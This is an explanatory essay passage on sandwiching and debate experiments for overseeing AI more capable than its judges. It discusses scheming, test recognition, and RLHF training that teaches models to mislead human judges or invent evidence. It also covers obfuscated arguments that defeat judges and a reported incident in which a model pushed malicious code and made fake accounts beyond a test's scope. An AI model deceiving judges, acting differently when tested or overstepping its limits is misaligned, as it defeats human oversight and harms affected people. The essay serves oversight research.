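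A judge that solves each problem independently and accepts only matching answers will approve a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. It therefore can't approve wrong answers more often than it gets those problems wrong itself. This limit gives excellent protection on school mathematics, which the judge could nearly always solve. In superhuman oversight the judge can't solve the problem, so the limit is close to 100%, and the judge would also reject right answers it hadn't found itself.

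Prover-estimator debate, an earlier protocol for debate between AIs, guaranteed honesty only on average over many questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a protocol whose guarantee holds for every claim. One AI, Alice, breaks a claim into sub-claims. The other, Bob, may object that the claim depends too heavily on a few of them, or may choose one to debate further. They continue until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge.

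In their example, Alice argues that most papers in a field support a statistical assumption, and says that two thirds do. If most papers do not support it, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks one at random from the two thirds she named, and the chance that she misdescribed it is at least (1/6) / (2/3), or 1/4. If the debate goes through three such levels, the chance of reaching a false sub-claim is at least (1/4)^3, or 1/64. About 300 repetitions would raise that to 99%, however rare false claims are in general.

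The guarantee requires that Alice can break a true claim down without making it depend on a few fragile parts. It also assumes that humans judge the final sub-claims correctly. In 1880, a debate about the aether could have ended with a physicist sincerely approving the false sub-claim that every wave needs something to travel through, and repeating the debate 300 times would have given the same verdict.

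## Models that are not trying to mislead

A judge's blind spot does harm only when a model makes an error that the judge can't detect because of it. In most sandwiching experiments, the chatbots make errors by accident, because they get a fact wrong or reason badly, and accidental errors are often easy to expose. A chatbot may give a different answer when asked again in a fresh conversation, or cite facts that don't support its answer when asked for evidence.

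Suppose a chatbot can't reliably answer a question and gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. The chance that it gives that answer in all of five new conversations is only about 8% (0.6^5), so a person who insists on five matching answers will usually notice that something is wrong. Participants in the experiments by Bowman's and Recchia's teams caught some errors with checks of this kind. These checks would not catch a model that was trying to mislead people, because it would give the same wrong answer each time.

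Some accidental errors are also consistent, such as a medical myth that appears often in a model's training data. But a protocol that catches inconsistent errors can score well with a cooperative model and still be of little use against errors backed by convincing arguments.

### Yudkowsky's conditions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the field's best-known pessimists, commented on a draft of Cotra's proposal in March 2021. His comments were friendlier than Cotra had expected. He described the problem as how to run a system that is smarter than people and searches for inputs, without it finding the inputs that fool them. He thought sandwiching could test a solution. Researchers would try to build a system that doesn't fool people who are easy to fool, and people who are harder to fool would check whether they had succeeded. He attached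 three conditions.

The system must not be so capable that it can fool the experts too. Otherwise they will approve its errors, and the researchers will record a success in the case where the method failed worst. An answer key partly solves this problem because the model's arguments cannot change it. Experiments with multiple-choice questions therefore meet the condition better than Cotra's medical example, in which doctors grade the advice, but only for questions that have a key.

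Sandwiching experiments also assume that the model does not anticipate experts checking its answers. A model that answers well because it expects a check may not answer well when no expert could check it. The assumption was safe for GPT-3 but is less safe for models trained on text about sandwiching. The tasks can also look very much like tests, as a two-choice quiz about a short story does.

Finally, researchers must not retry too often. Suppose they try 20 methods that don't work, each with a 5% chance of passing the experts' check by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, and the researchers would publish that one. This can happen even if no expert knowledge leaks into the methods.

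Commenting on Cotra's appendix about models beyond the best humans, Yudkowsky listed further differences between the experiment and the real case. The AI in the experiment might be too weak to model human psychology in detail, researchers might have optimised it only lightly, and it wouldn't have changed the world around it, as a much smarter system might. He didn't think these differences made the experiments useless, but he wanted researchers who reported a success to list the conditions that held in the experiment and might be necessary. The six caveats that Bowman and colleagues published the next year come close to such a list, but none is about a model that anticipates its checkers.

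Yudkowsky also hoped for AI that was, if possible, superhuman at engineering but worse than humans at modelling and manipulating people. Cotra agreed that this could be very good. Carro and colleagues have since chosen Claude Opus 4.5 as a debater partly because it was better than its judges at persuasion, which makes such AI look less likely.

### Scheming and not scheming

A scheming model could behave well in the test, so a success is informative mainly about models that do not scheme. Fabien Roger's *Protocol evaluations* expresses this as a sum. If U is the value of the outcome, combining usefulness and safety, then

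E[U] = P(scheming) × E[U | scheming] + P(no scheming) × E[U | no scheming]

A sandwiching experiment is a good way to estimate the expected value of the outcome if the AI isn't scheming, but it provides little evidence about the expected value if the AI is scheming or about how likely scheming is.

"Scheming" in this formula refers to the powerful future systems that developers want to oversee, not to the model in the experiment. Researchers therefore can't remove the first term by experimenting on a model that is obviously too weak to scheme.

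The same sum works for the probability of a disaster. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the future AI schemes, that disaster follows half the time if it does, and that disaster follows 10% of the time if it doesn't:

0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.14

Now suppose that a long series of excellent sandwiching results brings the last of these risks down from 10% to 1%:

0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.059

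The total falls from 14% to about 6%, which is a large improvement. But no number of further successes could bring it below 5%, because that much comes from scheming. With a 1% chance of scheming instead, the floor would be 0.5%. So people who disagree about how much sandwiching can achieve may really be disagreeing about how likely scheming is, and sandwiching experiments can't settle that. (Roger suggests thinking about the three unknown quantities separately, since an explicit calculation may not be the best guide to action.)

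### Misleading without intent

Training on human approval can also teach a model that isn't scheming to mislead people, without anybody intending it.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human feedback teaches models to mislead people. They trained one small language model to answer questions about the QuALITY stories and another to write programs, using automatic stand-ins for human raters to give the rewards. For the stories, one stand-in imitated people who had judged arguments about these questions, and another imitated the general preferences of chatbot users. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

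Real people then judged the models' outputs without knowing whether each came from before or after this training. The 35 people who judged answers about a story could read the story but had only three minutes. The ten programming students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it.

| Task | Change in approval (points) | Judges' error rate, before and after (%) | Wrong outputs approved, before and after (%) |
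|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward specific to the task | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Approval went up, but the outputs were hardly more correct than before. In the first row, the judges ended up wrong more than half the time. The programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't making less effort.

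Training made the models' errors harder to catch in ways that would make cross-examination less effective. Before training, a model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which exposed the error. Afterwards, its wrong arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and they passed the judges' own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the judges wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

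These numbers should be discounted heavily. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short during training that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The model being trained could rarely find the right answer, and the reward model, which didn't see the story at all, couldn't have recognised it. There was little left to learn except how to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the resulting model gave the same letter (A or B) about 98% of the time.

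They then switched to a newer model with room for the whole story, also gave the story to the reward model, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. They did this for only one of the three set-ups, the general reward, and didn't repeat the tests with human judges. Switching the model and making minor fixes removed the original pattern even when the stories were still cut short, although the model then learned very little.

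The objections to the programming result are weaker. Training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens (word fragments), which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But Chandna and colleagues write in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. Wen's team replies in the same version that many companies can't afford to train on long texts and that real raters don't have time to check long articles either.

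That reply is a weak defence of the word "unintended", since a developer who noticed these problems would fix them. It is a stronger point about superhuman oversight, where the model may be able to produce the right answer but the judge can't recognise it. Neither version of the experiment tested that combination, which matters most. In the original, neither the model nor its reward model could usually identify the right answer, and in the corrected version both had the story. The corrected version shows only that the problem goes away when the supervisor can recognise the right answer.

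Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and newer work shows this incentive affecting models' behavior without the truncated stories. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small language models play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, while another model played the juror. The prosecutor was supposed to use only the evidence on record, but its reward depended almost entirely on how much the juror's belief in the defendant's guilt rose over three exchanges.

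A sceptical juror started with a belief of 10%. The smaller of the two main models raised it by 49 points before training and by 86 points after training. The model also went from inventing about one claim per trial to inventing more than six. After training, the models also invented more claims when they played a house seller and a nutritionist, roles they had not been trained for.

Wei and colleagues then asked the models whether the invented claims were accurate. The models sometimes said they were, and did so more often after training, even when the claims were the same. So part of the problem was that the models had become worse at recognising their own inventions. A judge who asks such a model whether a claim is true will sometimes get a wrong answer even though the model is not trying to mislead.

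Models taught to recognise fabrications became almost perfect at it but used about as many misleading or coercive tactics as before. Telling them which tactics to avoid helped at first, but the effect faded during training, and the models sometimes listed the forbidden tactics correctly in their written reasoning and then used them in the speech. Penalising each misleading or coercive tactic worked better. It cut the number of such tactics by more than half, though it also made the models somewhat less persuasive. The penalties worked less well against false and distorted claims than against pressure on the juror.

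The juror was a language model, so this isn't evidence about how easily people fall for such claims. The trials also had no defence lawyer to point out that a claim wasn't in the record.

### Recognising a test

Yudkowsky's condition about a model anticipating its checkers was hypothetical in 2021. By 2026, evaluators regularly had to ask whether a model had behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested.

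The best-documented case is from July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated computer network with internet access switched on. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. No harm came of it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of 43 runs in which the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

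AISI researchers then recreated the situation in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

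Newer Claude models attacked less often in the recreated scenario, but they also remarked more often that they were in a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Any sandwiching success with a recent model could also have either explanation, and accuracy scores can't show which is correct.

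AISI similarly advises caution in reading the results of its tests of whether models continue sabotage that is already under way, partly because models increasingly recognise evaluations. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%. Opus 4.7 never did, and the caution applies most to that result.

More realistic tests can reduce the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models examined couldn't reliably tell the institute's test runs from real use, though it still lists test awareness as a limitation. Sandwiching experiments would be hard to make this realistic, because few real users ask a model to argue for one of two answers about a story they haven't read.

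Recognising a test changes the result only if the model then behaves differently, and nothing in the published sandwiching experiments suggests that their models did. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators take bad behaviour seriously even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Evaluators therefore have more reason to doubt a good result than to excuse a bad one when a model believes it is being tested.

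### Debaters who have to mislead

Defenders of debate can say that this criticism does not apply to their experiments, because a debater assigned the wrong answer can win only by misleading the judge. Khan and colleagues even selected each debater's arguments for persuasiveness, and debate still made human judges more accurate.

This is a good reply for ordinary misleading arguments. Training makes it stronger, because a debater that learns from its wins will find the judge's weaknesses whether or not anybody planned it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the Google DeepMind team that trained a critic for mathematics problems, discovered in this way how much their judge favoured long objections. They also ran training with prompts that told the model to behave badly. The rewards overrode the prompts and accuracy rose, more so with debate than without a critic. When they made the judge even weaker,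 the model without a critic learned to exploit it very quickly, but the model in debate did not.

Training that overrides a prompt to behave badly may not override an aim the model has acquired in some other way. A debater defending a wrong answer is also doing what the experimenter asked, so its performance shows how well it can mislead when instructed to, which GPT-4 did badly in 2023.

A result from Wen and colleagues is a reason to be careful about using deliberately misleading models as substitutes for accidentally misleading ones. An earlier method detected flawed programs almost without error by reading the internal activity of a model that researchers had trained to write them on cue. A similar method did little better than guessing on programs from Wen's own model, whose misleading style nobody had planned. The cut-off problem descriptions may have affected this comparison too, but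 it suggests that success against one kind of misleading model may not carry over to another.

### Cotra's reply on treachery

In proposing sandwiching, Cotra anticipated the objection that it wouldn't deal with a model that behaves helpfully in training and turns on people later. Cotra conceded much of this objection, was very unsure how relevant the experiments would be to that danger, and called it a weakness that the suggested projects weren't designed to expose such treachery. But Cotra thought that most other alignment research wasn't addressing treachery directly either, and that the research that was might not succeed.

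Cotra also had two more positive answers. One was that treachery, although perhaps the scariest single danger, doesn't dominate the total risk. A significant part comes from more ordinary failures, in which developers reward the wrong thing or make avoidable mistakes. Wen's and Wei's teams studied failures of this sort, and sandwiching is well suited to finding them. In terms of Roger's sum, Cotra was saying that the second term is worth improving even if the first stays the same.

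The other answer was a prediction by Cotra, who thought it pretty likely that small-scale treachery would appear before the full-blown kind, and that researchers who understood how models learn could look for it where it was most likely to occur. This works only if models go through a stage when they sometimes behave treacherously but aren't yet good at it, and if somebody is watching at the time.

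The Mythos 5 incident only partly fits Cotra's prediction. A capable model did something seriously wrong while researchers could still catch, recreate and study the behavior. But the model acted openly, its reasons were muddled, and AISI's published findings don't describe it as hiding long-term aims. The incident was therefore an early warning about models that overstep their limits, rather than an example of the small-scale treachery Cotra expected.

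Yudkowsky thought that some insight into what a system was thinking would give people "a couple of warning lights", but he expected competition to make developers continue despite them. Rohin Shah was more hopeful and suggested using such insight in training, so that developers could reward a model for reaching the right answer for the right reasons. Cotra was wary of this, because training a model to look good when examined with the available tools might teach it only to appear good. If the insight comes from the reasoning a model writes down, Mythos 5's invalid justifications are a problem for Shah's idea, because that reasoning may not reliably show why the model acts as it does.

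## Whether failures tell us more than successes

Many people who give little weight to sandwiching successes take the failures seriously. They consider sandwiching an easy test, because the model knows less than the experts, it probably isn't scheming, and someone knows the right answers. They expect a method that fails this test to fail on a superhuman system too, but think a method that passes might still fail under harder conditions.

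Failed sandwiching experiments sometimes tell us more than successful ones, depending on how likely a good method was to pass. In several of the best-known failures, a good method had a fair chance of failing.

### Debates between people

The argument predates sandwiching. In their 2019 paper for OpenAI, Irving and Askell asked whether people are good enough judges for debate to work. They wanted people to play the debaters too, because language models could not yet argue in ordinary language. Experimenters would choose questions with known answers and plausible wrong answers. The judge could check a few facts, but neither side could fit a complete proof into the debate. The experimenters would then see whether honesty was the winning strategy.

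Irving and Askell believed that alignment gets harder as AI becomes more capable, so a failed experiment might be easier to believe than a successful one. Their main worry was that an experiment would suggest a method works when it does not. If debate failed, researchers would have time to switch to another method, or policymakers could slow down dangerous development.

In one of their own games, for example, two people argue about whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal a single pixel to the judge. The honest player usually won in informal play. But a judge can also win by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible, because people struggle to invent details that fast. An AI might not struggle, so a success achieved this way would not be evidence about AI debaters.

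Another informal trial went wrong in the opposite direction. Two experts debated whether computers that make random choices can efficiently solve problems that other computers can't. The answer is probably no, but the layperson judging the debate misunderstood the question and believed the liar. The honest expert could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding, but didn't know about it because the format kept the judge quiet. In a later debate about quantum computers, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it picked the honest expert.

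A commenter on the paper contrasted it with Yudkowsky's "AI box" games, in which he played an AI and tried to talk a gatekeeper into letting it out. Yudkowsky wanted to show that a whole class of safety measures was inadequate. Irving and Askell also hoped to find out which methods work best. They thought that if one form of debate reliably beat another, that result might carry over to advanced AI even if the accuracy figures did not. The commenter doubted this because advanced AI will probably have different strengths from people, so the best form of debate for people may not be the best for AI.

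AI-box experiments and sandwiching experiments fail in different ways. If one gatekeeper opens the box, the claim that gatekeepers are reliable is false, however many others refuse. Most failures in the sandwiching literature are null results, in which a protocol made no measurable difference on average. A null result isn't a counterexample of that kind, and it can have many causes besides a bad method.

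### Which result should move belief more

Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that a method is sound, meaning that it would let experts oversee superhuman AI. The test is easy, so a sound method would pass it 90% of the time and a doomed one 60% of the time. The overall chance of a pass is

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.69

After a pass, the chance that the method is sound is 0.27 / 0.69, or 39%. After a failure, it is 0.03 / 0.31, or 10%. A pass raises that chance by 9 points and a failure lowers it by 20, which is consistent with the argument.

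Suppose the models in the experiment are too weak to use any method well, so a sound method passes only half the time and a doomed one 10% of the time. The same calculation then gives a very different answer.

| Test | Sound method passes | Doomed method passes | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test | 90% | 60% | 39% | 10% |
| Test with weak models | 50% | 10% | 68% | 19% |

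With weak models a pass raises belief by 38 points and a failure lowers it by only 11. The general rule is that the less expected result moves belief more. In exact terms,

P(pass) × rise after a pass = P(failure) × fall after a failure

Before a sandwiching experiment, the probability of success times the amount success would raise your confidence that humans could oversee superhuman AI should equal the probability of failure times the amount failure would lower it. Otherwise, you could predict which way the experiment would change your mind on average, and you should already have changed it. So if you think success is more likely than failure, a failure should change your confidence by more percentage points than a success would.

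For some tests, whether a failure tells us more than a success depends on how confident we already were in the method. Suppose sound methods pass a test 90% of the time and unsound ones pass it 20% of the time. Someone who starts out 70% confident that a method is sound expects a pass. They would learn more from a failure, which would cut their confidence to 23%, than from a pass, which would raise it to 91%. A sceptic who starts at 20% expects a failure, and would learn more from a pass, which would raise their confidence to 53%, than from a failure, which would lower it to 3%.

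This is a problem for sceptics who say that failures are more informative than successes, because on their own assumptions that can be true only if doomed methods pass quite often, roughly half the time or more. Some sceptics do believe this about sandwiching, since they think people can pass by trusting a model that is usually right. But then their case depends on the test being poor at catching doomed methods, and they should expect successes to be more informative than failures on a harder test.

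### A failure that later work seemed to overturn

The obvious case to try this on is debate about the QuALITY stories, where two null results came before the successes.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers to nearly 1,500 questions about stories. Each argument came with one to three short quotations from the story. The 194 judges, recruited online, had 90 seconds with the whole story. Some also saw the quotations, and others saw both the quotations and the arguments. The quotations helped, but adding the arguments did not help further. Accuracy figures are available for about half of the questions. On those, judges scored 68% with the story alone, 73% with the quotations, and 72% with both the quotations and the arguments.

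One possible explanation was that neither writer had answered the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, by paying ten writers to rebut the original arguments. They kept only the better half of the 32 judges from a pilot and gave them five minutes for each decision. Judges who saw only the story and the quotations were right 75% of the time, compared with 72% for those who also read the arguments and rebuttals. The difference was not statistically significant.

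Within two years, debates about stories from the same collection had produced the successes of Michael's and Khan's teams.

| Experiment | What the judge could read | Exchange | Compared with | Accuracy with debate / comparison (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | story for 90 seconds, quotations | one argument per side | story and quotations | 72 / 73 |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | story for 5 minutes, quotations | argument and rebuttal | story and quotations | 72 / 75 |
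| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | quotations only | 2.7 rounds on average | assigned consultancy | 84 / 74 |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | quotations only | three rounds | assigned consultancy | 88 / 78 |

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why they succeeded where Parrish's team had not. Their debates could always go on for another round, so a debater who lied risked exposure. Their judges could ask questions. Their judges also couldn't read the story, so they had to rely on the debaters. Parrish's judges could skim the text, and may have learned more from that than from what the writers told them.

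Later experiments cast doubt on the first two reasons. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. In debates of up to six rounds with AI judges, they found that extra rounds did not make the strongest judge more accurate, and weaker judges became less accurate after two rounds. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also saw no improvement from more turns, and Arnesen and colleagues found one turn as good as two. The evidence about length comes from AI judges, so it may not apply to people. Michael's judges had stopped after a single round in a quarter of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict.

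That leaves the hidden story and one other difference, which the table shows. In Parrish's main comparisons, both groups had the quotations that the writers had chosen for the two sides, so the experiments measured what arguments add to quotations. Michael's and Khan's teams compared the whole debate, including quotations, with a single consultant who might be hiding the important passage.

Seen this way, the results hardly conflict. Khan's AI judge also did best with quotations alone, which matches Parrish's finding with a different judge. The null results were good evidence that arguments add little to well-chosen quotations from a story, but poor evidence that debate is useless for supervision in general. Parrish and colleagues warned against that broader conclusion in their first paper.

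This failure did not predict failure when the story was completely hidden from the judge. Hiding it made the task harder for the judge but gave debate more opportunity to help, so a test can be easy for the judge and hard for the method at the same time.

### Other reasons a good method can fail

Even a sound method usually needs capable debaters, competent judges and enough data to pass. Suppose that each of these three conditions holds in 80% of experiments, independently of the others, and that a sound method passes only when all three hold. It then passes 0.8³, or 51%, of the time. That is about the figure for weak models in the table above, even though each condition usually holds.

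Weak debaters are the best-documented problem. When GPT-4 debated for Michael's team in 2023, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Michael and colleagues thought the model might not be good enough yet, or that they had not tuned its instructions enough. Their transcripts support this, since 35% of the quoted text in the AI debates repeated passages the debaters had already quoted, compared with 3% in the human debates. A few months later, Khan's team found an advantage for debate using a newer version of the model and more persuasive arguments.

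The three pairs of models that debate helped in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues were also the most capable ones. In the other two pairs, adding a critic made the judge much less likely to check anything. A laboratory that had tried only those two pairs would have reported a failure in 2026, with models far better than GPT-4. (General ability may not be the reason, since the critic in those pairs was also no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions.)

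This explanation doesn't fit Parrish's results. The researchers rated a sample of the writers' arguments and rebuttals, and the average was above 7 out of 10 for both right and wrong answers. Most rebuttals also responded directly to the opposing argument. But the researchers noticed that some questions about a story's mood or meaning were open to disagreement. A debater can't reliably lead a judge to the answer marked correct if the other answer is nearly as good.

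Judges differ a great deal as well. Each judge in the better half of Michael's group was right in at least 90% of human debates, and the top two made no mistakes in the 36 they judged between them. Irving and Askell expected such differences. They compared debate judges to forecasters, some of whom are consistently much better than others and improve with practice, and hoped that researchers could find or train "superjudges". A failure with average judges would therefore not rule out success with better ones.

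Parrish's first set of judges came from a website for small paid tasks and earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for a right answer. Of the 91 who answered a survey afterwards, 21 said they had decided to ignore the arguments because they didn't trust them. But the selected judges in the follow-up also did no better with arguments than without them, so poor judging explains at most part of the failure.

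Selecting judges by their accuracy would make the method depend on the right answers. Khan's team avoided this when it reduced its group from 30 judges to 21, selecting them by how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions.

Small samples can hide a real benefit. Michael's team compared 87 GPT-4 debates with 76 GPT-4 consultancies and found that judges were 2 points less accurate with debate. If you treat the sessions as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15 points worse to about 10 points better, so the null result is compatible with the 10-point benefit that the team measured for human debaters. The human experiment, with 154 debates and 96 consultancies, was also small enough that a true 10-point advantage would reach statistical significance only about half the time.

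Parrish's first experiment had nearly 1,500 questions, with three judges on each, so it would very probably have detected a benefit of that size. The follow-up used good arguments and selected judges. Together, these strengths make the null results unusually solid, although only about what the experiments measured. The null result from Recchia's team is weaker evidence because it could simply be due to the poor quality of GPT-4's suggestions.

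A later experiment casts doubt on the finding that extra turns don't help. Kenton's team called that finding a "mildly negative sign" in 2024, but added that it might change if models trained for debate and learned to use later turns well. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tried this in 2026 with their mathematics solver and critic. When they weakened the judge until it couldn't solve the problems itself, a third turn, in which the solver replied to the critic, kept the judge reliable for longer and made the solver more accurate. The weakened judge with the third turn did nearly as well as the standard judge without it. The researchers consider this only tentatively good news for debate, because the models didn't learn to write what the researchers had hoped for in the later turns.

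### When failures do deserve more weight

The original argument holds only if the test is easier than the real task in every way that affects the method. Sandwiching experiments are easier in some ways and harder in others. The models are weaker and less likely to scheme, but the judges may be strangers who have only 90 seconds. A company overseeing a superhuman system could train its judges for months and pay them well. Irving and Askell make a similar point when they call alignment engineering rather than science. Developers can train, reorganise or dismiss judges, whereas researchers who study how people normally reason have to accept them as they are.

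It also matters why the method failed. GPT-4 lost debates partly because it kept repeating quotations. A more capable model is less likely to do that, so the failure mainly shows that the experiment came too early. Khan's human judges went wrong in consultancy mostly because they couldn't get the key passages out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. A more capable consultant will hide those passages better, so this failure is a warning about stronger systems. Elasky and colleagues cite work by Engels and others on four oversight games, including debate, in which every protocol succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. Such a trend is a much worse sign for overseeing superhuman AI than a single null result.

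Researchers can often find out why an experiment failed by reading the transcripts, as Michael's and Khan's teams did. Without that explanation, a null result could be due to the method, the models, the judges or the sample.

The view that failures tell us more than successes is appealing partly because relying on a doomed method could be catastrophic, while discarding a sound one wastes an opportunity. That is a good reason to demand more evidence before deploying a method than before dropping it, but it doesn't make the evidence from a failed experiment any stronger. Researchers can also drop methods too readily. Anyone who had given up on debate in 2022 because of the titles of Parrish's papers would have abandoned a protocol that soon did much better.

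Defenders of a method can explain away its failures by blaming weak models or small budgets. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael says that models aren't yet very good at debating or judging, and expects debate to need investment on the scale of what companies already spend on RLHF to give competitive results. He may well be right, but if every failure is explained this way, no experiment can count against debate. Someone who discounts a failure because sound methods often fail should have expected that failure beforehand, and would have to be correspondingly impressed by a success. Before the experiment, researchers can write down how likely a sound method and an unsound one are to fail, which makes it harder to adjust these estimates afterwards.

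These probabilities also change as models improve. Weak debating was a plausible explanation for the GPT-4 result in 2023, but it would be a much less plausible one for Claude Opus 4.5, which debated little-known science in the experiment by Carro's team. A finding that debate made no difference there would therefore have counted against the method far more than the GPT-4 result did. Another success with a hidden story would surprise hardly anyone by now, so it should change few minds.

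## The reply that the experiments build tools and find failures early

Many of the people who run sandwiching experiments want to do more than learn whether humans could oversee superhuman AI. They also want to build tools that overseers of stronger systems will need, and to find problems while models are still too weak to do much harm. Both are reasons to run an experiment even if another success would change few minds. Someone can accept these reasons and still agree with the critics that a success proves little.

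Cotra's 2021 proposal relies heavily on this defence. Cotra wrote that engineers make much of their progress by building prototypes and improving them, and that alignment researchers could do the same by practising on models that know more than some of their supervisors. Running a prototype engine for an hour can show its builders which bolts work loose, even though it doesn't prove that the finished engine will run for ten years. The comparison is limited because engineers also test the finished engine before anyone depends on it, and nobody knows how to do that for a system whose work no expert can check.

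Cotra expected the practice to help in three ways, one of which is by building practical know-how. Any method that works will probably depend on human feedback and on AI tools that help people judge, so details matter, such as whom to hire as judges, how to train them, how to word the questions and how to combine the verdicts. Cotra expected people to work most of this out eventually, but thought learning it sooner would help, especially if powerful AI arrives soon.

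Another benefit is that people would be better off in the years before superintelligence. If developers learn at each stage to get reliable help from models on work that is hard to measure, such as forecasting, policy advice or alignment research, people will have good assistants by the time dangerous systems appear. Otherwise AI will mostly help people whose goals are easy to measure, such as clicks or profits.

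The experiments might also discover or confirm a lasting solution. Theorists mostly look for methods that would work even if models learned in the worst possible way. Such a method may not exist, but experiments could find one that works for the way models actually learn. Cotra thought the objection about treacherous models applied mainly to this hope, which she estimated made up between a third and three quarters of the value of the work. By that estimate, a quarter to two thirds of the value would remain even for someone who gave this hope no weight.

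Rohin Shah considered the research a reasonable baseline that people should drop only if they had a better idea. Cotra later argued in an essay that naive training strategies would probably lead to an AI takeover. When a reader asked whether that meant giving up on sandwiching, Cotra said she was still fairly optimistic about it.

### Obfuscated arguments

The best example of finding a failure early slightly predates the term "sandwiching". *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems before judges who knew little physics. Much went wrong, and the researchers could fix most of it. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, so the researchers made each side state separate claims and then continued the debate on one of them. Dishonest debaters also made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the researchers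 let the other side question a teammate of the speaker who had seen the debate only up to the ambiguous statement.

Judges hired online were often inattentive, so the researchers accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. This gave them judges who were careful but knew little physics, as the sandwiching experiment required. The screening method is a good example of the know-how Cotra had in mind.

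They could not fix one problem. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could say where.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose two people debate whether 8,633 is a prime number, and pretend that the number is far too large for anyone to find its divisors. A quick test reveals that it isn't prime without revealing what divides it, so both debaters know the truth. The dishonest one says that it is prime and makes four claims: no number from 2 to 23 divides it, none from 24 to 46, none from 47 to 69 and none from 70 to 92. (There is no need to go further, because a number that isn't prime always has a divisor no larger than its square root, which here is just under 93.)

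One of the four claims is false, since 89 × 97 = 8,633, but the honest debater can only guess which. With a big enough number, the dishonest debater can keep splitting every range into four. After ten rounds there are 4^10 ranges, or about a million, and if the number is the product of two primes, only one range contains a divisor. A judge who checks a single range will almost certainly find that the claim about it is true.

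The honest debater can insist that a long argument contains a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest critic can say the same about a correct one. In both cases, the judge sees nearly every step pass inspection.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this trick to fool judges, because the honest debater could explain that finding divisors is much harder than checking the quick test. Their physics debates, about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, were more troubling. The honest arguments in these debates were also long, and two had reached about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single claim, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable.

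They concluded that a judge can trust a long argument only if random checks would probably expose a flaw. They probably would if the argument isn't too long, or if it would take many mistakes to make its conclusion false. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either kind.

Irving and others had raised the theoretical possibility of arguments whose flaws an honest debater couldn't find years before. The experiments showed that people could often produce such arguments in ordinary language, which makes the problem look much less exotic. The experiments didn't measure how often these arguments would defeat debate, and the researchers hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Barnes has since conceded that the honest debaters might have done better by using several independent lines of evidence.

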